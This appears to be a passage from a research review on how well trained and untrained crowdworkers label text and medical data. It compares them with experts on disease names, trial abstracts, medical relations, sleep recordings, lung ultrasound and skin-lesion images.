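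Much of the gain in recall may have come from the workflow. In the 2018 project, one worker wrote all the questions for a verb and the others could only check them, so they could not add any the first worker had missed. Roit and colleagues had two workers write questions independently and a third merge them. The reference also started from the two groups' combined answers, which makes it easy to miss a role that neither group had found. Still, the training seems to have mattered, because in *QA-Align* (2021), a later project that followed the same protocol, a single worker per verb matched the quality that Roit and colleagues reported.

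*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) tested 34 strategies by collecting 68,000 labels on four tasks: estimating the number of people in a photograph, rating the sentiment of a tweet, finding the odd word out in a list, and judging whether a tweet was credible. Screening workers for the mental skills a task required and giving them basic training both produced better labels than schemes that only changed the incentives, such as the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This held whether Mitra and colleagues scored workers against experts or against the crowd's most common answer. The four tasks need only ordinary perception and judgment, though, so the result doesn't extend to tasks that need professional expertise.

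### Who gives the feedback

Feedback from experts takes time, so a requester might want to have the best workers give it instead. Nangia and colleagues tested this in one of the few trials that assigned workers to different methods at random, although the workers were writing multiple-choice questions about short passages rather than labelling.

All workers earned at least $15 an hour. One group only wrote questions, and another also wrote a short explanation of each question. The remaining two groups took a tutorial and completed three practice rounds. After each round, graders scored the questions, the workers got feedback, and the top 80% went on. Experts graded all three rounds for one of these groups. For the other, experts graded the first round and then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the other two rounds.

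Nangia and colleagues wanted questions that people can answer but models can't. They measured this by the gap between human accuracy and the accuracy of two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on the questions where all the human checkers agreed.

| Method | Cost per question | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Writing with explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
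| Training, crowd graders | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, expert graders | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Using workers as graders was worse and more expensive than using experts. The expert version cost only $4.23 per question, including the experts' time. The promoted workers were the best of their group, but their grades had an alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts, so workers who received their feedback were learning partly from noise.

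The explanations were a failure. In a sample of 100, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were empty phrases that could fit any question.

The benefit of expert training is less certain than the last row suggests. Checkers agreed unanimously on 58% of the expert-trained group's questions and 71% of the untrained group's. Across all sampled questions, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.0 points for the expert-trained group and 3.3 for the untrained group. Training produced more hard questions, but also more doubtful ones that had to be filtered out. The workers who reached the final round were also the best fifth of those who finished the tutorial, so their advantage comes from both selection and teaching. Neither this trial nor the studies by Liu and by Roit can separate the two effects.

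### Hidden questions, pay and removal

Passing a test once does not guarantee good work later, so requesters mix questions with known answers into the real ones. Liu and colleagues put five of these in each of the second, fourth and eighth batches of 20, and removed anyone whose accuracy on the last ten known-answer questions fell below 80%. They had noticed that workers who start well usually stay accurate, so they checked less and less often.

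A ten-question check does not reliably separate good workers from weak ones. If the pass mark is eight, a worker who is right 90% of the time would fail 7% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time. More checks catch more of the weaker workers but also remove more good ones by chance, and the requester pays for each response even though the correct answer is already known.

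Hidden questions are good at finding workers who guess or have stopped trying, but they catch an error that workers share only if the requester has written a question about it. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that people tend to get wrong if they have not understood the criteria. An expert has to know which mistakes to expect, which is the difficult part on an unfamiliar subject.

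*Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2026) uses test questions to weight workers instead of removing them. Annotators judge whether entries in two databases' vocabularies mean the same thing. Some of the pairs are "seed" pairs with known answers, and a worker who gets 8 of 10 right has a trust score of 0.8. For each real pair, the system adds up the trust scores of everyone who answered "equivalent", divides by the number of annotators, and accepts the pair if the result is above 0.5.

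As printed, this formula can only make the system reject more pairs. A trust score is never above 1, so weighting lowers the support for "equivalent" without changing the "not equivalent" votes. Suppose six annotators with a trust score of 0.8 say two entries are equivalent, and four with a score of 0.5, no better than guessing, say they are not. A majority vote would accept the pair, but its weighted score is 6 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.48, so the system rejects it. The logarithmic weights used in annotator models would give the four guessers no weight.

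Qiang and colleagues report large improvements when 10% to 60% of annotators are experts, but they simulated all 100 annotators and assumed that people do equally well on seeds and on real pairs. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold. There is reason to doubt it here because the correct seed pairs come from matches on which the reference and the matching program already agree, while the real questions are the ones on which the two differ. An annotator could therefore do very well on these seeds but badly on the real questions.

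Pay mostly affects how hard people try. Low pay gives careful workers a reason to leave, as Fort and colleagues argued, but workers can't learn a rule from being paid well. Nangia and colleagues paid all four groups well, and the groups still produced different work. The type of payment matters too. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and found that their preferences often conflict with researchers' assumptions and that they value reliable pay. Liu and colleagues paid 50 cents per batch and a $1 bonus for finishing all ten, so workers knew the size of the bonus in advance.

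Removing a worker prevents only their future bad labels, and it matters most for the few workers who do much of the labelling. The requester must still drop the labels already collected or pay someone else to redo them.

### Workers who use a language model

All these checks depend on the person who passes the test also doing the work. The 2023 estimate of AI use on Mechanical Turk is too old to use as a current figure, but the checks were already vulnerable to that year's models.

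In Zhang and colleagues' test of correctness, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts', compared with 0.73 for two weaker OpenAI models and 0.03 for the carefully selected workers. A worker who had pasted the articles into GPT-4 would probably have looked like the best annotator in the study. Hidden questions would not expose such a worker, because requesters choose questions with clear answers, which a model is most likely to get right.

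Attention checks were losing their value before crowdworkers began using language models. Hauser and Schwarz (2016), in *Attentive Turkers*, found that Mechanical Turk workers did better on these checks than college participants, and had predicted this because the workers learn. A worker who has seen hundreds of checks recognises the next one. A language model given the whole text will usually follow the instruction hidden in it, even if the worker has not read the text.

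Written explanations have the same problem. Nangia and colleagues could spot lazy workers by their duplicated and clumsy explanations, but a model would write a fluent and different one each time. Records of behaviour may stay useful a little longer. Zhang and colleagues logged when workers scrolled and when they chose a score, and so found the one who seemed not to read. But a worker can fake reading time by leaving the page open for five minutes.

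Whether this harms the labels depends on what the requester wanted. If the model is right, the requester has paid a person for labels the model would have produced for less. If the requester wanted human opinions, the labels are useless for that purpose, however accurate they look. The model's mistakes do the most harm, because workers who rely on it repeat the same errors.

### What is left of "cheap" and "crowd"

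Snow and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per label and accepted anyone who wanted to do the work. The later projects kept far fewer workers and spent more on each.

| Project | People at the start | People kept | Cost of selection and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 took the test | 12 | $42.80 per person kept |
| Roit and colleagues | 30 trained | 11 | 2 paid hours, plus half an hour of a trainer's time, per trainee |
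| Nangia and colleagues, expert graders | 150 finished the tutorial | about 20% | about $120 per person kept, for 6 to 7 hours |

Zhang and colleagues' figure is low partly because the test paid about 2 dollars an hour, and most people who took it got nothing further. At the 15 dollars an hour that Nangia and colleagues aimed for, the test alone would have cost about 1,500 dollars in wages, or 125 dollars for each of the 12 workers.

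Training pays off if the project is large enough. Including expert time, it added about $2.50 to the cost of each of the roughly 1,580 questions that Nangia and colleagues collected. If the same writers had produced 10,000, it would have added about 40 cents to each. After training, a question cost $1.75, the same as from an untrained worker. For small datasets, trained crowdworkers can cost as much as specialists. The undergraduates in Passonneau and Carpenter's project cost about 70 cents per sentence, not far above the 54 cents that Roit and colleagues paid per verb, though the tasks differ.

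Eleven people who have read the same guide and been corrected by the same trainer are more like a small staff working from home than a crowd. Training reduces their random errors, as intended, but it also leaves fewer independent opinions to combine. If the trainer misunderstands a rule, all eleven will make the same mistake, and their agreement will be high even though their labels are wrong.

### A rule or the knowledge behind it

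The successes here mostly come from teaching people a convention. *Cicero* (2018), a paper on having workers argue over their answers, calls the official guidelines for the residence relation "deceptively complex". Under these guidelines, holding national office is evidence that someone lives in the country, but being a city official is not evidence that they live in the city. A worker can learn this rule from two examples, whereas general education would not teach it and is not needed to learn it. Liu and colleagues expect their method to generalise best where there are clear criteria to teach.

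Instructions can also convey some specialist knowledge. For example, a guide can tell workers that "positive" lymph nodes contain cancer, which prevents an error that collecting more votes would not fix. This works for mistakes that an expert has foreseen, but a physician reading an unusual note draws on thousands of facts that nobody has written into a guide and that two hours of practice can't cover.

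A researcher could find out which of the two a training course has taught by testing workers on cases that the guidelines don't mention. Liu et al. and Roit et al. tested their workers on the same kind of item they had practised on. Zhang et al.'s final task comes closest to a transfer test. Workers who had matched the experts almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions about summaries moved on to a related job with new instructions, and their scores on it showed no clear relation to the experts' scores.

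## Biomedical and clinical text

Crowdworkers have labelled many kinds of medical text, in tasks that vary greatly in how much medical knowledge they require. Some workers only had to identify whether a trial was randomised, while others had to judge whether one disease is a type of another. Most of the text came from PubMed, a free database of medical research abstracts.

### What a lay reader can take from one sentence

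*A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (Nye, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents labels for 5,000 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments at random. One abstract describes the participants as fourteen children aged 5 to 13, twelve with "infantile autism full syndrome present" and two with "atypical pervasive developmental disorder".

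A careful reader with no medical training can mark "fourteen" as the size of the trial, "children" and the two ages as the age group, and "autism" as the condition. They can tell from the grammar that the twelve and the two are subgroups. But they would need to know how psychiatrists group these diagnoses to tell whether the trial tested fourteen children with autism or only twelve. They may also mistake "full syndrome present", which is part of the formal name of a diagnosis, for a remark about severity.

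The children took a placebo or a drug called Org 2766. The finished corpus labels the drug "Adrenocorticotropic Hormone", a heading from MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. The drug's name gives no hint of a hormone, but workers chose from the headings that the library had already attached to the article. Only one of the headings matched to this trial's text names a substance, so a lay reader could find the right one by elimination.

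### Finding the randomised trials

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, keeps a register of controlled trials and uses volunteers to find new ones. According to *Working with a new kind of team*, a volunteer reads a title and abstract and labels the record as a randomised or nearly randomised trial, a reject, or unsure. This takes very little medical knowledge, because someone who knows to look for "randomly assigned" can classify a trial of a drug they have never heard of.

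According to *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*, trials make up only about 4% of the records that a broad search finds in Embase, a large medical database. Cochrane therefore removes the obvious cases before the volunteers judge the rest. Records that Embase has already tagged as trials go straight to the register, and a program discards any record it rates as less than 10% likely to be a trial.

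Wallace, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying reports of randomized controlled trials (RCTs)*, estimated that a program and a crowd of volunteers together find 95% to 99% of trials, with 60% to 80% less effort than manual screening alone. Because the estimate is for the combination, it doesn't show how a volunteer compares with a trained screener. A program trained on the volunteers' labels, described in *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, found 99% of trials, including in tests on outside data.

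### Marking the names of diseases and drugs

Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts*, had crowdworkers highlight every disease in 589 abstracts from the NCBI Disease Corpus, which trained annotators had already labelled. Scoring required an exact match, so highlighting "breast cancer" where the reference had "early onset breast cancer" counted as both a miss and a false positive.

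Of 346 people who took a true-or-false test on the rules, 145 passed with at least 80% and went on to label. Each first worked through four training abstracts and saw after each one what they had missed or wrongly marked. Fifteen workers labelled each remaining abstract and were paid 6 cents each. The job took nine days and cost $573.60.

Good and colleagues counted how many of the fifteen workers had marked each phrase and kept the phrases with enough votes. When one vote was enough, the crowd found 98% of the reference names, but fewer than half of its marks were right. Requiring all fifteen votes raised the share of correct marks to 98%, but the crowd then found only 27% of the names. F1 was highest, at 0.872, with a cut-off of six votes. The best cut-off was below a majority probably because workers who recognised the same disease highlighted different lengths of the phrase and split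 the vote. Good and colleagues chose the cut-off by checking against the reference, so a team without one would need some expert labels to set it.

With one worker per abstract, F1 was 0.78. It rose to 0.87 with eight workers and then levelled off, so eight would have matched fifteen for about half the money. The remaining disagreements with the reference were mostly systematic. In one sentence, 13 of the 15 workers marked "febrile convulsions", which the reference left out, although it included "benign familial infantile convulsions" and "fever" in other abstracts. In another, 11 workers marked "X-linked recessive Lesch-Nyhan syndrome" where the reference had only the last two words.

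These disagreements look more like differences in convention than medical mistakes. The official guidelines ran to nearly 1,000 words and left some choices to the annotators' judgment. The choice to include a phrase such as "early onset" in a disease name probably depended on whether a medical vocabulary had an entry for the longer name. The workers had shorter rules and no such vocabulary. A disease-finding program trained on their labels reached an F1 of 0.739 on the corpus's test abstracts, compared with 0.785 for the same program trained on the reference labels. Part of that gap may also come from convention, because the test labels followed the official guidelines.

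In *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*, Zhai, Lingren and colleagues (2013) had five workers at a time label clinical trial announcements for 3 cents a task. According to Good and colleagues, the combined labels reached an F1 of 0.87 for drug names and 0.96 for linking each drug to details such as its dose. Linking is presumably easier because the dose tends to appear next to the drug name.

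### Patients, treatments and outcomes

In the first stage of Nye and colleagues' study, workers highlighted not just names but all the words in an abstract that described the trial's participants, its treatments or the outcomes it measured. Each worker labelled only one of these three categories at a time, to keep the instructions short. At least three of the 579 workers labelled each abstract. Two medical students labelled 200 abstracts as the reference, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 for participants, 0.69 for treatments and 0.62 for outcomes.

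Individual workers scored poorly against the crowd's combined labels, with an average F1 of 0.30 for participants and 0.10 for outcomes. The combined labels were much better. The table shows their F1 against the students' labels, where a word counted as correct if either student had marked it.

| Way of combining the workers | Participants | Treatments | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.623 |
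| Dawid and Skene's model | 0.686 | 0.650 | 0.629 |
| The same model, also using neighbouring words | 0.698 | 0.683 | 0.593 |

Majority voting mostly failed by leaving words out. For participants, 90% of the words it kept were right, but it found only about half the words the students had marked. The last method found more and became the basis for the second stage, although it was the worst of the three on outcomes. Such poor individual labels, with perhaps three per abstract, combine surprisingly well. The models may have given heavy weight to a few reliable workers, as they did with the players of Phrase Detectives.

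In the second stage, workers labelled details inside the highlighted passages, such as age, sample size or type of treatment. Nye and colleagues invited only the better workers from the participants task to do the treatments and outcomes tasks. Three medical professionals, hired as freelancers, supplied the reference labels. They agreed with each other less than the students had, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.59. The best combined crowd labels had an F1 of 0.63 for participants, 0.54 for treatments and 0.76 for outcomes. Most disagreements were over how many words to highlight. For example, some workers marked all of "underwent conventional total knee arthroplasty" as surgery and others marked only the last three words. Workers also overlooked repeated mentions of the same fact.

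Matching MeSH headings to words needs the most medical knowledge, and the evidence on how well workers do it is the weakest. Nye and colleagues counted how often workers attached each common heading to some part of the text, but this doesn't show whether they used the headings correctly. The crowd was also not entirely lay, since several workers mentioned that they were nurses or had other medical training, and some said that was why they had chosen the task.

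*EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) suggests that part of the trouble with outcomes was the definition. Three annotators labelled outcomes in 500 abstracts and relabelled them in 140 from the corpus by Nye and colleagues, using a guideline written jointly by clinicians and language researchers. Their agreement was 0.76, compared with 0.62 between the two medical students. The figures are only loosely comparable, since the new guideline covers only clinically meaningful outcomes in the results and conclusions. Scoring the old crowd labels against the new ones on the 140 shared abstracts would show how much of the crowd's shortfall came from the old instructions.

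### Does the drug treat the disease?

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, compared expert and crowd judgements of whether a sentence expresses a relation between two medical terms, such as a drug treating a disease or a disease causing a symptom. A program had picked the sentences because a medical database listed their two terms as related, so every sentence came with a suspected relation. For 975 sentences, one third-year medical student per sentence judged whether the suspected relation was there, at a cost of about $2.00 each. Fifteen crowdworkers also read each sentence and ticked any of twelve relations, "other" or "none", for a total of $0.66 per sentence. That is a third of the expert price, though Dumitrache and colleagues call it two thirds.

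The crowd's combined labels had higher F1 scores than the students' labels, at 0.907 versus 0.844 for "cause" and 0.966 versus 0.912 for "treat".

The comparison favoured the crowd in several ways. It set fifteen readers against one, and Dumitrache and colleagues say that several experts per sentence would have been better. They also reported the crowd's score at the cut-off where it was highest. Where the crowd and the student agreed, their shared label became the reference, so a mistake they both made counted as correct. Where they disagreed, the researchers chose the label, dropping 47 cases they couldn't settle.

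The students tended to label relations that they knew to be true, even when the sentence did not state them. One sentence reports that a man was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease it causes, but does not state what the relation is. The student labelled it "cause". Crowdworkers more often noticed a relation in the sentence but attached it to the wrong pair of terms. In a sentence about flu treatments "such as antivirals and antibiotics", some ticked "treat", although the question was about how antivirals relate to antibiotics.

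Prior knowledge can also mislead lay readers. According to one sentence in the study, too much insulin raises the risk of diabetes. Nearly all the crowdworkers labelled it "treat", presumably because most people have heard that insulin treats diabetes. The student rejected the label, and the researchers agreed.

Other projects have made the same kind of judgment cheaper by dividing it up. In *Combining machine learning, crowdsourcing and expert knowledge to detect chemical-induced diseases*, programs first found the names of chemicals and diseases, and workers only judged whether a given sentence linked one chemical to one disease. Of 290 workers, 134 passed a quiz, and each of the 5,160 questions went to five of those who passed. The work took seven hours and cost $763.92, or about 15 cents a question. In *A crowdsourcing workflow for extracting chemical-induced disease relations from free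 text*, workers see a single sentence for some chemical-disease pairs and the whole abstract for others.

### Keeping the disagreement

Most projects record the winning label and discard how the votes split. Dumitrache and colleagues argue that the split is informative, because workers often disagree when the sentence is vague. In their earlier study of 90 sentences, two experts chose the same relation only 30% of the time, and the sentences that divided the crowd tended to be unclear when reread.

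They therefore give each sentence a score for each relation. The score is the number of ticks for that relation, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the ticks. In one sentence about a bone disease that follows kidney failure, ten workers ticked "cause", two ticked "symptom" and three other relations got one tick each:

score for cause = 10 / √(10² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.97

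In a second sentence, "diagnose" got seven ticks, "treat" and "associated with" got three each, and two other options got one each. The scores are 7 / √69 = 0.84 for "diagnose" and 3 / √69 = 0.36 for "treat". With a cut-off of 0.5, the sentence becomes an example of "diagnose" with a weight of 0.84 and a counterexample of "treat" with a weight of 0.64. A program trained with these weights learns less from the doubtful cases.

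For "cause", a program trained on the weighted votes of fifteen workers reached an F1 of 0.642, against 0.638 for one trained on the students' labels and 0.483 for one trained on a single worker's labels. These scores are limited evidence for keeping the disagreement, because Dumitrache and colleagues did not train a program on the plain majority vote of the same fifteen workers. The gain over one worker may come from the extra votes rather than the weights.

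Scores like these also can't distinguish a vague sentence from one that workers didn't understand, and workers can agree about a sentence that is unclear. One sentence lists the disease pellagra, followed by "lack of niacin" in brackets. In another, some patients with von Willebrand disease, a bleeding disorder, bleed into their joints when they have too little factor VIII, a clotting protein. The crowd's score for "treat" was zero for both sentences, but the student ticked it for both, perhaps reasoning that supplying a missing substance helps. The researchers sided with the student on pellagra and with the crowd on von Willebrand disease. Each decision is defensible, but it is hard to justify both with the same rule.

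### Checking a medical vocabulary

SNOMED CT is a large vocabulary for recording diagnoses and other clinical facts. Its entries are linked by relations, such as one disorder being a kind of another. Checkers have to decide whether each relation is true without a sentence to consult, whereas a label about a sentence depends mainly on what the sentence expresses.

In *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors*, Mortensen, Minty and colleagues (2014) had a crowd and medical experts check 200 of these relations, and the crowd was about as accurate as the experts. In an earlier pilot, *Ontology Quality Assurance with the Crowd*, Mortensen, Musen and Noy (2013) found that the crowd identified the experts' errors with 86% accuracy.

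These results suggest that crowds can do tasks that require knowledge not given in the text. But Mortensen (2015) is more cautious in *Crowdsourcing ontology verification*, which also covers a vocabulary for describing genes. The crowd did reasonably well on relations that experts considered easy and that had useful definitions. A good definition supplies much of the missing knowledge, so the task becomes closer to reading a sentence. Mortensen concludes that crowds can take over the easy relations so that experts have time for the hard ones, but can't replace the experts.

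### Clinical notes

Hospital notes and reports contain patients' details, so hospitals have to control who reads them. According to *A crowdsourcing framework for medical data sets*, public crowds are unsuitable for medical records because the records are sensitive and complex. As a result, there is far less evidence on clinical notes than on published abstracts.

One way to avoid identifying patients is to show workers single sentences. In *Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations*, Cocos, Masino and colleagues took sentences from reports on ear scans and asked workers whether each described a normal or an abnormal finding. A sentence such as "The stapes is thickened" does not identify anyone. Because workers do not see the rest of the report, the method suits only questions that one sentence can answer.

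Cocos and colleagues had two experts label 340 sentences, with a kappa of 0.848, and kept the 323 on which the experts agreed. Removing the doubtful cases made the test a little easier. They did not screen the 56 crowdworkers for medical knowledge, and individual workers labelled 93.5% of the test sentences correctly on average. At least two workers labelled each of another 717 sentences, with more added if the first ones disagreed, for less than $600 in total. A simple program was 86% accurate when trained on the crowd's labels and 84% accurate with the same number of expert labels.

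Radiologists use some ordinary words in unusual ways. An "unremarkable" ear canal is good news, but lay readers could easily misjudge it, as they could the "positive" lymph nodes in the earlier example. Cocos and colleagues probably prevented that error by including a sentence with "unremarkable" among the examples they showed to workers. They also tested a program that detects whether text is positive or negative in tone. It had no medical training, but after they replaced words such as "unremarkable" with "good", it labelled 70.4% of the sentences correctly. Tone is therefore enough to label many of the sentences, though the workers labelled more of them correctly.

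Workers also rated their confidence. Their labels were right 97.5% of the time when they were very confident and 53.4% of the time when they were not confident, which is hardly better than guessing. *Crowd control*, which covers text from electronic health records, also recommends using such ratings to find labels that need an expert's attention.

### Where the boundary lies

The table lists the paid studies that compared a crowd with a reference, ordered roughly by how much medical knowledge they seem to need.

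| Study and label | Items | Workers per item | Reference | Crowd's score | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and colleagues, diseases | 589 abstracts | 15 | Trained annotators | F1 0.87 | $0.90 |
| Zhai and colleagues, drugs | Over 1,000 trial announcements | 5 | Expert annotators | F1 0.87 | $0.15 per task |
| Nye and colleagues, participants, treatments, outcomes | 5,000 abstracts, 200 of them scored | 3 or more | Two medical students | F1 0.59–0.70 | – |
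| Cocos and colleagues, normal or abnormal | 717 sentences | 2 or more | Two experts | 93.5% for one worker | Under $0.84 |
| Dumitrache and colleagues, cause and treat | 975 sentences | 15 | One student, then the researchers | F1 0.91 and 0.97 | $0.66 |

The scores are lowest where workers had to decide how many words to highlight, which medical professionals also disagreed on, and highest on a judgment about drugs and diseases, so they don't fall as the tasks become more medical. F1 scores for highlighted words and for whole sentences aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the mistakes the researchers describe. Lay readers did well when the text stated the answer, even if it was full of unfamiliar terms. Medical knowledge sometimes made the experts worse at the relation task.

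Adding workers helped up to about eight for disease names and ten for relations. In many of the remaining disputes, most of the crowd had made the same choice. Splitting the work up made each question shorter and cheaper. It may also have improved the labels, but we can't tell, because none of these researchers gave workers the same task both whole and in pieces. Training again mainly taught conventions. Good and colleagues report that feedback on practice abstracts worked better than instructions alone, and it taught workers which words to include in a disease name rather than what the disease is.

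Lay readers did better on questions of medical fact when a definition, a short list of headings or an example containing the word "unremarkable" gave them the fact. Without it, confidence ratings can help a project decide which items to send to a specialist, but they would have missed the sentence about insulin and diabetes if the workers who misread it were sure of their answer.

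## Medical images and recordings

Lay readers did well on medical text when a sentence stated the answer. Scans and recordings contain no such sentence, so annotators have to learn what a finding looks like, which they can sometimes do without learning the medicine behind it. Sleep researchers, for example, look for sleep spindles, which are short bursts of brain activity linked to memory. On a recording, a spindle appears as a train of waves that swells and fades, with 11 to 16 peaks a second, and lasts at least half a second. Someone who knows nothing about the brain can learn to spot that shape from a few examples.

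Ørting, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis*, distinguish tasks that depend mostly on what is visible, such as outlining an organ, from tasks that depend more on prior knowledge, such as diagnosing a whole image. Researchers can sometimes replace the diagnosis with a visual question. In one study of emphysema, a lung disease, workers chose which of two scans looked more like a third instead of naming the pattern of damage.

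### Sleep spindles in brain recordings

Warby and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2014. *Massive online data annotation, crowdsourcing to generate high quality sleep spindle annotations* (Lacourse, Yetton and colleagues, 2020) reports that an average of five experts and eleven Mechanical Turk workers marked the sleep spindles in each stretch of recording from 110 sleepers. Measured against the experts' combined marks, the average expert and the workers' combined marks both had an F1 of 0.67. The workers' combined marks also beat the automatic detectors.

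An F1 of 0.67 is better than it looks because experts are not very consistent on this task. In *Inter-expert and intra-expert reliability in sleep spindle scoring*, a study of 24 sleep technologists, Wendt, Welinder and colleagues found that when the same technologist marked a recording more than once, the marks agreed at an average F1 of only 0.72.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sleep spindle detection based on non-experts* that the crowd's result also depended on the experts. Like Good and colleagues with disease names, Warby and colleagues counted a mark only if it had enough support, and they chose the cut-off that gave the best match with the experts. Zhao and colleagues instead chose the cut-off at which individual lay annotators agreed best with their own group.

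Zhao and colleagues' 168 annotators were computing and engineering students who had read a manual on sleep spindles and passed a graded practice session. At least 20 of them marked each recording. Against the consensus of five technologists, their combined marks reached an F1 of 0.78 in stage 2 sleep and 0.68 in the deeper stage 3. These scores count only the spindles that students were sure about. The researchers tried three ways of handling unsure marks and reported that this one matched the experts best, so the experts still influenced the result a little.

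Lacourse and colleagues, whose team included Warby, repeated the experiment with 695 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker did ten practice trials with feedback, and a median of 18 workers marked each 25-second stretch of recording. The workers' combined marks had an F1 of about 0.8 against the technologists' consensus. The average technologist had an F1 of 0.76 against a consensus that left out their own marks. Three to ten workers per stretch were enough.

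Several design choices probably helped the workers. They marked only recordings of younger people, on which the technologists also did better (0.76, against 0.65 for older people). The matching rule was lenient, since two one-second marks counted as the same spindle if they overlapped by about a third of a second. The technologists saw a single channel on a web page, whereas they usually see several channels and the whole night. Lacourse and colleagues acknowledge that a more familiar display might have improved the expert labels.

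### Contests with feedback and prizes

Users of DiagnosUs, a phone app made by the company Centaur Labs, compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. They see the answer to some images immediately after judging them. Only images with known answers count towards the score, and users can't tell in advance which ones these are.

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used the app to label six-second lung ultrasound clips. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that run down from the surface of the lung and are a sign of congestion. They labelled each clip as having no B-lines, discrete B-lines or confluent B-lines, which have merged into a wide band. Six specialists labelled 195 clips for feedback and 198 for testing, and their majority label was the reference.

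Anyone could join, but 45% of the 426 users reported medical experience. The app counted an answer only if the user had matched the known labels on at least 80% of recent feedback clips. Only 114 people ever met this standard, and those with medical experience gave 65% of the answers that counted. Duggan and colleagues call the resulting group "semiskilled labelers", which is more accurate than calling them an untrained crowd.

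The crowd's combined label matched the reference on 87.9% of the test clips, while the average specialist matched it on 85.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But each specialist had helped to set the reference. When Duggan and colleagues compared each specialist with the majority of the other five, the specialists' average fell to 80.8%, and the crowd scored 87.4% against the same references. The crowd was therefore better than a typical specialist at predicting what a panel of specialists would say. The comparison could not show the crowd to be better than the panel, because the panel's verdict was the standard.

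The total hides large differences between the types of clip. The table uses the majority of all six specialists as the reference.

| Reference label | Test clips | Crowd | Average specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The crowd owed its lead to normal clips, which made up 70% of the test. It got only half of the clips with discrete B-lines right, compared with 63.9% for the specialists. The specialists' score is inflated because their own votes counted towards the reference answers, and with only 36 clips the gap could be chance. Still, these clips would matter most to a hospital that wants a program to detect early congestion. If the three types had been equally common, the crowd would have scored 76.1% and the average specialist 78.2%. With the majority vote of the other five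 specialists as the reference, the crowd would still have led, by 76.9% to 71.2%.

The app's feedback may have spread some errors. The project had 1,991 clips that no specialist had labelled. Once enough of the top users agreed on a label for one, the app showed it to everyone else as the "correct" answer. Users who disagreed lost points, even if they were right. If the top users tended to overlook discrete B-lines, the app would have taught others to overlook them too. Duggan and colleagues could check this by having specialists label a sample of those clips.

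The contest took under six days and paid 1,100 dollars in prizes, or 46 cents for each of the 2,384 clips, not counting any fee for the app. Six specialists would have needed about 62 hours in total to label the same clips at the speed they worked.

### Seven kinds of skin lesion

Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, used the same app to collect 144,383 opinions in two weeks on which of seven types of skin lesion each photograph showed. The most popular answer was right 78.1% of the time, while individual dermatologists with at least ten years of experience had averaged 74.7% in an earlier study. The reference diagnoses were more reliable than in most image studies, because biopsies had confirmed the cancers. But the two groups did not work under the same conditions, and the crowd had practised on images from the same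 collection and seen the answers to those.

Here too, "nonexpert" needs qualifying. Of the 315 people who gave opinions, 56.5% were medical students and only about 10% said they had no medical experience. But nearly two thirds had no experience in dermatology, so most were new to the task. Sixty people gave three quarters of the answers.

The average participant was right on only 43% of test images. Better participants answered more often, so 58% of all answers on those images were right, and voting raised the accuracy by another 20 percentage points. Images typically received 24 answers. If every image had been equally hard and the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other six types, a vote of that size would almost never have been wrong. The crowd's remaining errors therefore probably come from lesions that mislead many people in the same way, or that nobody can identify from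 a photograph. On practice images, for example, participants mistook ordinary moles for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, 14% of the time.

In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020), Rinner, Kittler and colleagues report that non-experts on their own platform also reached expert accuracy as a group, so the evidence for this finding doesn't come only from Centaur Labs' app. The researchers recruited partly through scientific meetings and mailing lists, so their participants probably weren't all laypeople either.

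AI models can now also provide such labels. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which a modern model diagnosed skin lesions better than readers with under three years of experience, but worse than those with more than ten.

### Photographs of the retina

Eye studies have come closer to testing ordinary crowdworkers. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* (2016), Mechanical Turk workers judged 84 photographs after a short training exercise. Two experts had chosen the images using set criteria for disease. Some workers had "Masters" status, which Amazon gave for a good record. The workers' 5,389 answers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 71% against the expert labels.

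Such workers would catch most cases but raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 people screened had a diseased retina, they would flag 87 of them along with 261 healthy people, so three out of four people flagged would be healthy. This could still save a specialist's time, because the other 652 people would not need a second look. Whether missing 13 people with the disease is acceptable depends on how often people come back for screening.

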